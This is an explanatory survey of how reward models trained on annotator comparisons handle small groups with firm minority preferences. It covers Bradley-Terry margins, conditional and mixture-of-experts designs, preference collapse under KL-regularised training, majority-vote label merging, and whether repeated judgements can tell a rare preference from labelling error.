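# Do minority annotator preferences survive capacity limits and load balancing in reward model training?

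## Reward models, annotators and what it means for a preference to survive

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output, usually a chatbot's answer to a prompt. Developers train it on the judgements of annotators, people who compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. In much of the research, a program makes these judgements instead of a person. Developers then use the scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

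Annotators sometimes disagree out of carelessness, and sometimes because a few of them firmly hold preferences that most do not share. A standard reward model cannot represent both sides of such a disagreement because it gives each answer the same score for everyone. Conditional reward models address this by making the score also depend on the person judging or on the context. How much they help a small group is less clear. It depends on how much of the model's capacity goes to the group and, if the model consists of several sub-networks, on training penalties that push them to share the work equally (load balancing). No published experiment appears to vary group size, the number of sub-networks and the strength of the balancing together with real annotators, so the evidence is partial, and much of it comes from simulations.

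Suppose 1,000 annotators compare pairs of answers to medical questions. Both answers in each pair contain the same correct facts, but one is reassuring and the other blunt. Of the annotators, 950 prefer the reassuring answer, and the other 50 prefer the blunt one because they want to know the odds before they hear anything comforting. The two groups agree on everything else, such as accuracy and clarity. The 50 hold a minority preference, which is a stable preference held by a small share of annotators, whatever their demographic group. Its support rate, the share of the training population that holds it, is 5%.

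Neither side is making a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study of how developers aggregate feedback, cites earlier work in which disagreement among annotators reflected real semantic, moral and cultural differences. But *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that a comparison between two answers doesn't record why the annotator chose one, how strongly she preferred it, or whether she was choosing for herself or for the public good. In the data, a blunt answer preferred by one of the 50 therefore looks the same as a blunt answer chosen accidentally by one of the 950.

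### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin, and its sign shows which answer the model scores higher. If the reassuring answer scores 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5, the margin is 1.5 and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that an annotator will choose the reassuring answer.

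Training fits the scores to the annotators' choices. For each comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the reassuring reply scores 1.5 higher than the blunt one, the loss is 0.20 when the annotator chose the reassuring reply and 1.70 when the annotator chose the blunt one. The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total loss over many thousands of comparisons.

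Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, since only the margin enters the formula. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that comparisons carry no information about the scale of the scores, so scores fitted to different people may differ greatly in size. The sign of the margin can still be compared across people. The reassuring answer's score minus the blunt answer's should be positive for the 950 and negative for the 50.

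Developers can use a reward model's scores to steer a chatbot in more than one way. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. Another method, best-of-n, requires no further training of the chatbot. The chatbot writes n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Companies also combine several reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training with three: one built from the "Love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot gave to its answers, one built from expert annotators' comparisons for helpfulness, and one for detecting harmful content.

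Steering magnifies small margins. Suppose the reassuring answer outscores the blunt one by only 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that margin is nearly a tie, 52% against 48%. But best-of-n with these two candidates returns the reassuring answer every time. A preference can therefore be missing from what the chatbot writes even when the predicted probabilities still faintly reflect it.

### Making the score depend on the person

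*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) explains the appeal of a conditional reward model with a small game. A player picks one of two answers, and then a randomly drawn user says whether she likes it. In the medical case, the player does best by always picking the reassuring answer, which pleases 95% of users. If the player learns who the user is before picking, the figure rises to 100%, and the whole gain goes to the 5% who prefer the other answer.

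There is too little data to train a separate reward model for each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) notes that each user supplies only a few comparisons, so a model trained on them alone overfits, meaning it memorises the examples and predicts new ones badly. Nearly all designs therefore share most of the network among users and let a small part vary.

The simplest varying part is an embedding, a short list of numbers stored for each user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) treats this as the standard design in work on personalisation, and Barreto and colleagues use it. A shared network describes each answer by a set of features, the user's embedding says how much she values each feature, and the score is the weighted sum:

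user's identity → her weights; prompt and answer → features; weights × features → score

Say there are two features, warmth and directness. The reassuring answer has 1 for warmth and 0 for directness, and the blunt answer has the reverse. One of the 950, with weights of 2.0 on warmth and 0.5 on directness, scores the two answers 2.0 and 0.5, the same margin of 1.5 as before. One of the 50 has these weights swapped, so her margin is −1.5. In a real model, the network learns its own unnamed features during training, using only the choices and a label saying which annotator made each one.

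A latent-variable model stores nothing about the user in advance. It infers a description of her from choices she has already made. In variational preference learning, the method that Poddar and colleagues introduced, a network called an encoder takes in several of a user's past comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a hidden (latent) variable. A second network scores answers given that variable:

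her past choices → encoder → latent variable; latent variable and answer → scorer → score

If a user has picked the blunter answer in six of eight earlier comparisons, the encoder should place her near others with a similar record, and the scorer should then favour the blunter answer in a ninth pair. The only extra information the developer needs is which comparisons came from the same annotator. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) makes the split between earlier and new comparisons explicit by inferring each user's preferences from a reference set of choices and computing her rewards for a separate target set. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found a weakness in this design, which is that the latent variable can end up carrying no information.

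The remaining design is the mixture of experts. Here the model contains several sub-models, the experts, and a router that assigns each of them a weight for a given input. MiCRo, the system that Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, built, has a handful of experts that each score answers in their own way:

prompt and context → router → weights; answers → each expert's prediction; weights × predictions → final prediction

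Suppose one expert has a margin of 1.5 in favour of the reassuring answer and a second has the same margin in favour of the blunt one. The first predicts that the reassuring answer will be chosen with probability 0.82, and the second with probability 0.18. If the router weights them 0.95 and 0.05, the mixture gives a probability of 0.79. Reversing the weights gives 0.21. Shen and colleagues mix the experts' probabilities in this way. *PrefMoE* (2026), which describes a reward model for sequences of states and actions rather than text, mixes the experts' scores before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. With the first set of weights, that also gives about 0.79.

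The router's input matters much more. In MiCRo's first stage of training, the router receives only the prompt, so two people who type the same medical question get the same weights. Even an expert that captures the blunt preference perfectly cannot be switched on for the 50 and off for everyone else. The second stage adapts the router to added context, such as an instruction from the user or a record of earlier interactions, and leaves the experts unchanged.

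It is too early to rank the designs. Barreto and colleagues reproduced the test of Poddar and colleagues as closely as they could on the public UltraFeedback dataset. Their embedding model predicted 61.61% of choices correctly, compared with the 61.49% Poddar and colleagues had reported for the latent variable model. The test covered new comparisons by users already in the training data, but a small group also needs the model to work for members who never annotated anything.

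### What "capacity" refers to

In the literature, "capacity" refers to several quantities, and a limit on one can hurt a small group even when the others are plentiful.

In the sense closest to ordinary machine learning, capacity is a model's ability to represent differences between people. It depends on how many parameters the model can use for those differences and how strongly training discourages it from doing so. In an embedding model, much of this depends on the number of features. A network with too few features cannot represent rare distinctions, but Barreto and colleagues warn that one with too many may become a collection of independent reward models, one per annotator, with no shared features that could be used for a new annotator. In their experiments, they simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, and they varied how much the users disagreed. Accuracy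 stayed almost the same under heavy disagreement only when the model learned at least 32 features, well over twice the number that generated the data.

Discouraging large weights is called regularisation. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of the same form and adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of each user's weights, because training was unstable without it. The same penalty formula applies to every user, but the evidence that counteracts it grows with the number of comparisons a user has made. The weights of someone with four comparisons therefore end up closer to zero than those of someone with four hundred. Weights of zero give a margin of zero on every pair, so the model treats that user as having no preferences.

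Capacity can also mean the number of experts. In MiCRo the developer fixes this number before training, without knowing how many distinct groups the annotators form. If there are more groups than experts, some groups must share an expert. Even if there is a spare expert, the 50 may still not get it, because nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss reserves it for them. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 language models with between 2 and 1,024 experts per layer and found that performance kept improving as the experts' total parameters grew. This doesn't show that more experts would preserve a minority's preferences, because they measured average loss on text, which could improve while predictions for a small group got worse. The experts in these models also sit inside the layers, and the router sends them tokens (words or fragments of words) instead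 of people or their preferences.

Those language models also have another capacity limit, a cap on how many inputs one expert may process. The cap is needed because experts often run on different chips, and an overloaded chip delays the rest. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, describes a standing tension between specialisation, which may well be uneven, and efficient execution, which needs an even load. *DynaMoE* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which each expert accepts at most c × T/N tokens, where T is the number of tokens in a batch, N is the number of experts and c is the capacity factor. According to Li and colleagues, a common value for c is 2, and tokens above the cap either go to the next-best expert or skip the layer.

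In the medical case, with 1,000 inputs, four experts and a capacity factor of 2, each expert can take at most 500 inputs. If all 950 reassuring inputs belong with one expert, 450 of them overflow, while the 50 blunt inputs never come near the limit. Such a cap affects a small group only indirectly, when the majority's overflow goes to the expert that the group was using. In MiCRo and PrefMoE, every expert contributes to every input, with larger or smaller weights, so no expert can overflow. Language models can also do without the cap. Li and colleagues found that "dropless" routing, which processes every token, gave a small but consistent improvement.

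### Learned, absorbed or erased

Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging whether the blunt preference survived training. A model that favours the reassuring answer for everybody predicts 95% of the medical choices correctly but gets all 50 choices of the blunt answer wrong. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) construct a more extreme case, with two groups of equal size that choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups reproduces the overall 50–50 split exactly but is off by 60 percentage points on each group. Testing whether a minority preference survived therefore requires checking the model against the minority's own choices, on comparisons it did not see in training.

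The preference is *learned* if the model predicts those choices from the information it would normally have about the user (her identity, her past comparisons or the context). For the 50, this means the model scores the reassuring answer lower than the other answer on new medical pairs.

A preference is *absorbed* if the model fails that test but a few examples from the group are enough to recover the preference without retraining the experts or the scorer. Papers in this literature mostly agree on what counts as a few. Shenfeld and colleagues need 10 to 20 answers from a new user, and Barreto and colleagues use between 10 and 30 in most of their experiments. Which part of the model the examples may change depends on the design. With user embeddings, the developer fits a new set of weights and leaves the shared features alone, as *LoRe* (2025) also does for users absent from training. In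 a mixture, only the router changes. In a latent-variable model, the developer can search directly for a value of the latent variable that reproduces the examples. If one exists, the scorer still distinguishes the two kinds of user, and the encoder caused the failure.

If even that fails, the preference is *erased*. This happens at least in simulation. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model without distinguishing between annotators, then refitted its final layer to each new user with ten examples. It did no better than the same model with no adaptation, while an embedding model given the same ten examples predicted about 70% of the users' choices correctly. Both models started from the same pretrained language model and were trained on the same comparisons, so the information was in the data, but training without annotator labels had failed to turn it into features that a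 user's examples could pick out. The simulated users had many mixed tastes and no distinct 5% group, so the experiment doesn't show how small a group must be before its preference is erased.

Calling a preference "erased" is always a claim about a particular trained model and a particular number of examples. Thirty examples may recover a preference that ten did not, and the developer can train again as long as the original comparisons exist.

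The preference counts as recovered only if the model gets the group's medical choices right and keeps the judgements that the group shares with everyone else. The second condition is needed because a model could otherwise pass the recovery test by reversing the sign of all its scores. An ordinary reward model scores reassuring answers above blunt ones, so the reversal would put blunt answers first, and ten medical comparisons might be enough to cause it. But the 50 annotators want accurate and clear answers as much as anyone, and the reversed model would give higher scores to inaccurate and muddled ones.

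## Why a single reward function follows the majority

A short calculation shows how much higher an ordinary reward model scores the reassuring answer, and why the 50 dissenters cannot reverse the ranking.

### One contested pair

A share e of annotators prefer the blunt answer, B, to the reassuring answer, A. The training data contain only the pooled comparisons, with no record of who made them. Most methods covered by the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also take pooled pairwise preferences as their only input.

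Write m for the margin, r(A) − r(B). An annotator who prefers A adds −ln σ(m) to the Bradley-Terry loss, and one who prefers B adds −ln(1 − σ(m)). The average loss on this pair is therefore

L(m) = −(1 − e) ln σ(m) − e ln(1 − σ(m))

and its gradient is

dL/dm = −(1 − e)(1 − σ(m)) + e σ(m) = σ(m) − (1 − e)

Training moves the margin m against the gradient until the gradient is zero, at σ(m) = 1 − e, which gives m = ln((1 − e)/e). For the 50 annotators out of 1,000, e = 0.05 and the margin is ln 19, or about 2.9. If the group were twice as large, e would be 0.1 and the margin would be ln 9, or about 2.2.

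Doubling the minority thus lowers the model's confidence in A from 95% to 90%. The model still picks A for everybody until e passes one half, so on this pair it is wrong about every annotator in the minority.

A single reward function follows the majority even though minority comparisons also contribute to the loss. When most annotators prefer response A to response B, training has to settle on a margin m, the reward for A minus the reward for B. At m = 0, every comparison pulls on m with the same strength, so the larger group sets the direction. As m grows, the pull of each comparison favoring A weakens and the pull of each comparison favoring B strengthens. At m = 2.2, one annotator who prefers B pulls nine times as hard as one who prefers A, so 100 people balance 900. The minority greatly reduces the margin but doesn't change its sign. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions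 leaves the gradient unchanged, and MiCRo (Shen et al.) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error on a divided population.

With three or more answers, a single reward function does not always follow the majority. One set of scores has to fit many pairs, and if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank answers by their total number of wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so the model scores red highest although three of the five prefer blue to red.

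*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that Bradley-Terry reward learning fails basic standards for voting rules. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that it still satisfies several of them under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. These results offer a small group little protection. A rare preference can win by accident because of which other options are in the data, as red beat blue only because green was also included.

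### How policy training magnifies the margin

Best-of-n turns even a near-tie into a certainty. Reinforcement learning comes close to doing the same, and a formula gives the size of the effect. The usual penalty for drifting from the original chatbot is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved. The chatbot that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty writes answer y with a probability proportional to

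π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original chatbot. For two answers, training multiplies the original odds of A over B by exp(m/β). Since exp(m) equals (1 − e)/e, the multiplier is ((1 − e)/e)^(1/β). With e = 0.1 and β = 0.1 it is 9 to the 10th power, or about 3.5 billion. A chatbot that used to write both answers equally often now writes the blunt one about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

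| Share preferring B | Margin | Odds of A over B in the reward model | Odds in the chatbot, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 2.3 | 4,800 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 4 | 1 million |
| 10% | 2.20 | 9 | 3.5 billion |
| 5% | 2.94 | 19 | 6 trillion |

The last column assumes that the original chatbot had no leaning either way. Its penalty of 0.1 is at the top of the usual range, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put at 0.01 to 0.1 in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. At 0.01, the exponent is 100. They prove the same result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the chatbot concentrates on the top-scored answer as the penalty approaches zero,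 which is a definite loss to anyone whose own criteria put a different answer first.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They begin with a chatbot trained under no penalty, which writes only the majority's answer even if annotators split 51% to 49%. They also stress that the reward model need not cause the collapse. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss recovers the true shares, and policy training distorts them afterwards.

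Their main argument concerns the original chatbot more than the strength of the penalty. Suppose it gave the blunt answer 99% of the time before training. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the reassuring answer by nine, and the chatbot still gives the blunt answer 92% of the time, even though nine in ten annotators prefer the reassuring one. So the original chatbot's probabilities can outweigh the majority's preference as well as the minority's. If the original chatbot gives an answer a probability of zero, no reward can raise it.

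At β = 0.1, a 99-to-1 preference in the original model no longer matters, because the reward outweighs it by a factor of about 35 million. But the odds between two particular texts can be far more lopsided. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the original model's preference between them was very often close to 0% or 100%. They suspect differences in length are the cause, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.6, about 43 extra tokens are enough to cancel a factor of 3.5 billion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly concludes that training amplifies flattering answers very little where the original model was already confident. The table therefore shows only the reward's effect. The chatbot's final behavior also depends on the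 original model and on whether developers stop training before it reaches the optimum.

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose matching regularisation, which replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, −log π(y). The optimal chatbot then gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so a 90–10 split among annotators becomes a 90–10 split in its answers. The method produced gibberish when applied to all possible texts. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. A second version applies the matching only to texts that are reasonably likely under the original model. It cut the mismatch between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's by 29% on Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% on OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). With the penalty setting at 0.1, the mismatch on Llama-2-7B fell less, from 1.53 to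 1.33.

In later work, Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, one for variety and one for closeness to the original chatbot, so that developers can adjust them separately. One setting gives full proportionality, but they got the best results between that and standard training. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward function with a set, chosen so that the share of functions favouring an answer equals the share of annotators who do. This method does not require labels for annotators' groups. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also aims for outcomes in proportion to the population. The trade-off is that only the limiting case of its method always ranks answers as pairwise majorities do.

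Proportional answers are still worse than knowing which answer each user prefers. If 10% of users prefer blunt answers and the chatbot gives everyone blunt answers 10% of the time, a user in the minority gets the answer she prefers one time in ten, and a user in the majority is disappointed equally often. Overall, users get the answer they prefer 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the time, compared with 90% if the chatbot always gives the reassuring answer. Proportional answering does produce some blunt answers, which helps if users can ask for several answers and choose one. However, it doesn't direct those answers to the people who want them, as a conditional model could.

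### What merging the labels removes

The calculation assumed that every annotator's choice enters the loss. In many datasets, however, several people judge each pair and developers keep only the majority's choice, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard practice.

If 10% of a population prefers the blunt answer and three annotators are drawn at random, that answer wins the vote only if at least two of them prefer it, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With five annotators, the probability is 0.9%. The reward model then fits a margin of 3.5 or 4.8, instead of the 2.2 it would fit to individual votes, even before policy training multiplies the margin. Merging the votes also deletes the record of who chose what, which methods based on user embeddings or latent variables need. The original release of HelpSteer2, a public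 set of rated answers, also left out the examples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them.

Disagreement of this kind is common. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They trained reward models on merged and on unmerged labels and tested them on 500 new examples from each dataset. On a scale from 1 to 5, one model trained on merged HelpSteer2 scores rated the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed, and still 1.34 points apart where they had strong and opposite preferences.

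Keeping all the labels helped less than the calculation suggests. On MultiPref, it lowered a Bradley-Terry model's average confidence from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed, but the model remained about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. This is probably because the calculation lets each pair have its own margin, while a real network has to predict a new pair's margin from the text, which may not show that people would disagree about it.

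*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, reports the broadest experiment on these choices with real people. The researchers recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs. Raters of the same pair disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers trained seven language models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, mostly by DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

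One experiment compared five ways of handling disagreement:

| Labels used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives because keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than voting did, but their results support a narrower claim. Keeping every rating also yields more training examples, and requiring full agreement discards most of them, so the amount of data may explain part of the differences between the methods. It can't easily explain why averaging beat voting, since both leave one label per item. But with about three raters per item and five possible ratings, many votes must have ended in ties, which the study broke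 at random. Majority voting would then resemble picking a rater at random, and the two methods did produce similar results. Lower toxicity as judged by GPT-4o-mini also doesn't show that the trained models had learned what the dissenting raters preferred.

Coarser rating scales also weakened the effect. The five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225 and a binary one by 0.198. Ali and colleagues made the shorter scales by collapsing the original ratings and dropped the neutral ones for the binary version, so here too the amount of data varied with the format. The training method made a bigger difference. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that converts each rating into a numerical reward, cut it by 0.020.

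In another experiment, they trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from different social groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. All three differences were small but statistically significant, and pooled training would have blended them into one model. Social groups are an imperfect stand-in for minority preferences, though. Agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement, so each group contained many of the disagreements found in the whole sample.

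### The case for following the majority

Many questions have a right answer, and a developer wants the chatbot to give it every time. If 10% of annotators mistakenly prefer an answer with the wrong drug dose, nobody benefits from a chatbot that recommends that dose to one patient in ten, so the developer would want the multiplication by 3.5 billion. Majority voting also helps here, because if three annotators each err independently 10% of the time, their majority errs 2.8% of the time. The same calculation removed most of the blunt preference, and it gives the same result whether or not the 10% are mistaken.

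Slocum and colleagues, whose aim is to preserve variety, acknowledge this advantage. In the dataset for their chat experiments, annotators disagree 37% of the time, and the researchers cite earlier work that attributes much of this to random noise. Overweighting the majority filters out this noise. In their tests on mathematics problems, standard DPO did best on easy and medium questions. The more varied models did better only on hard ones, where they had many attempts and needed just one to succeed. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that a β below 1 may be useful when the reward model fits its data badly, because it can correct the scale of the scores.

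*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, an ICML 2026 paper, also gives a theoretical defence of RLHF. It analyses how useful RLHF makes a chatbot on average across users with diverse preferences. If the answers compared in training come from the same distribution as the original chatbot's answers, the result is nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. Otherwise, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is compatible with everything above, because the average across users can be high even if a small group gets nothing. Whether a high average is good enough depends on how much that group loses, so some training objectives give more weight to the worst-served group.

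Developers may also want a single answer for everyone that differs from the majority's. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who would have a chatbot refuse a request if any users believe it should. This rule gives everyone the same answer but lets a minority decide it. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons cannot implement the rule, because its reward margin between two responses changes sign only where annotators are evenly split.

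## Telling a rare preference from a labelling error

Suppose each of 1,000 annotators judges one medical pair, and 100 of them choose the blunt answer. This could happen because all 1,000 prefer the reassuring answer and each had a 10% chance of choosing the blunt one by mistake, or because 100 of them prefer the blunt answer and nobody made a mistake.

The pooled comparisons cannot distinguish a rare preference from a labelling error. In both cases, a randomly drawn annotator chooses the blunt answer with probability 0.1, so the likelihood of k blunt choices among n annotators is proportional to 0.1^k × 0.9^(n−k). Collecting ten million judgements instead of a thousand would not help, and an ordinary reward model fits the same margin of 2.2 to both.

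### Asking the same people again

The remedy is to collect several judgements on the same issue from each person and to record who made them. Say each of the 1,000 annotators judges five different medical pairs, each with a reassuring and a blunt answer. The pooled share of blunt choices is still 10%, or 500 out of 5,000. But if these are independent mistakes, the probability that one person makes at least four of them is

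5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

so the developer should expect about 0.5 such people among 1,000. If 100 annotators consistently prefer blunt answers, there will be 100.

Real annotators probably differ in taste and make mistakes. Each population in this table chooses the blunt answer 10% of the time overall. The columns show the expected number of people who chose it a given number of times out of five.

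| Population of 1,000 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer reassuring answers and err 10% of the time | 918.5 | 81.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 prefer blunt answers, nobody errs | 900.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 50 prefer blunt answers, everyone errs 5.6% of the time | 923.8 | 27.5 | 48.7 |
| 200 click at random, 800 always choose reassuring answers | 837.5 | 125.0 | 37.5 |

Counting only the people with four or five blunt choices could mislead, because a group of 200 random clickers includes nearly as many such people as a group of 50 with a real preference. The two cases can be told apart by the middle column, which contains most random clickers but few people with a firm preference.

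Two judgements per person would not be enough to tell a rare preference from a labelling error. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that two are enough to measure how much of the disagreement is persistent. The developer does this by comparing how often two different annotators disagree with how often one annotator contradicts herself. In all four populations, two different annotators disagree 18% of the time. When everyone errs 10% of the time, each annotator also contradicts herself 18% of the time, so the gap is zero. When 100 people have a firm preference and nobody errs, the gap is 18 points. But carelessness can be a stable trait too, so the gap is similar in the population where 50 people have a real preference (7.5 points) and the one with random clickers (8 points).

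Random clickers also look the same in the data as attentive people who see no difference between the answers and choose at random because the form requires a choice. Saravanan and colleagues show that adding a "no preference" option reveals how common such people are. In their simulations, a program had to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise, or ask further questions. It did little better than guessing when it had only single anonymous choices, and it reliably identified when each decision was right only when it had both repeated judgements and a "no preference" option. The simulated data followed the assumptions of the theorems, so the simulations check the mathematics more than they test whether the method works on people.

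Repeated comparisons can also fail to separate a rare preference from an error for simpler reasons. An annotator who sees the same pair twice may remember her first choice, which is why the example uses five different pairs. An annotator who misread the instructions as asking for the shorter answer may choose the blunt one every time. Saravanan and colleagues count such differences in how people understand the task as persistent disagreement, along with differences in values.

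### What single choices can reveal

Without repeated judgements, a developer can still look for signs of a minority preference in the pattern of choices across many different pairs. A statistical model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters produces the observed probabilities. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (AISTATS), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) proved that preference types are not identifiable when each user makes one choice between two answers. They assume that scores are weighted sums of features, as in an embedding model. For example, if half the users have certain weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if no user had a preference.

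The same cancellation affects small groups. Two users with opposite weights together contribute one expected vote to each answer, and so do two indifferent users. A population of 900 people who like reassurance and 100 with exactly opposite weights therefore produces the same probabilities on every possible pair as a population of 800 who like reassurance and 200 who are indifferent. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish the two populations.

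Asking users to choose among three answers can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose a balanced answer is added between the blunt and the reassuring one, and half the users score the three answers 2, 0 and −2 while the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Each pair still splits evenly, but when users pick their favourite of the three, about 44% choose the blunt answer, 44% the reassuring one and 12% the balanced one. Indifferent users would pick each a third of the time. Using an earlier theorem from econometrics, Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice among three from each of infinitely many users identifies the whole distribution of weights, if the answers vary enough in their features and the developer assigns them independently of users' preferences. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reached a similar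 conclusion for a model in which liking one answer can be correlated with liking another. Choices among three identify a single pattern of correlation, whereas infinitely many patterns fit the same pairwise data.

Letting users choose among three phrases instead of two brought a modest gain in a simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues. The simulation had three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made a single choice. The algorithm alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. The models correctly predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of the opposed groups' choices when users chose between two phrases, and 58.4% for both groups when users chose among three. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types known reached 76.0% and 77.3%. Each opposed group made up 30% of the users, so the experiment provides little evidence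 about a group of 5%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that anonymous pairwise comparisons of at least five items do identify a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types, apart from rare special cases such as types with exactly opposite preferences. The medical annotators are not exact opposites, because both groups want accurate answers, so their disagreement could in principle be detected from pairwise comparisons. But the theorem assumes that there are exactly two types, that both follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the developer knows the exact probability for every pair. Preference datasets rarely come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. MultiPref, for instance, has only two candidate answers per prompt.

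Linking many pairwise choices to each user also works, but the more features users can differ on, the more choices are needed. Five were enough in the medical example because they all concerned directness. A developer would know to collect those five only if they already suspected that annotators disagree about directness.

### What noise filters remove

Many developers try to remove labelling errors before training, often by dropping the labels on which a model has the highest loss. A reward model trained on the pooled medical choices has a loss of 0.11 on each reassuring choice and 2.30 on each blunt one. A filter that drops the tenth of comparisons with the highest loss will remove every blunt choice, whether it was a real preference or a mistake.

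These filters can remove a lot of data. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), the noise detector Cleanlab flagged 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset (125,334 of 321,600). *WorldPM* (2025) describes a filter that drops every comparison in which an existing reward model scores the answer the human rejected higher than the one the human chose. On data from the question-and-answer site Quora, this filter improved results on all the benchmarks tested. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) found that removing 20% to 30% of the comparisons gave the best results.

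These are real gains, but *Clean First, Align Later* used the rate of wins and ties and the average reward. Overall measures like these could not have detected the loss of a small group's preferences.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) compared ten methods for learning from unreliable labels, including several that train only on low-loss examples. Rare classes had higher losses, and in one case this selection discarded all the correctly labelled examples of two classes, leaving the model with zero accuracy on them. Although rare diseases differ from rare opinions, the same problem applies to both, because a model has a high loss on examples too rare for it to learn as well as on mislabelled ones.

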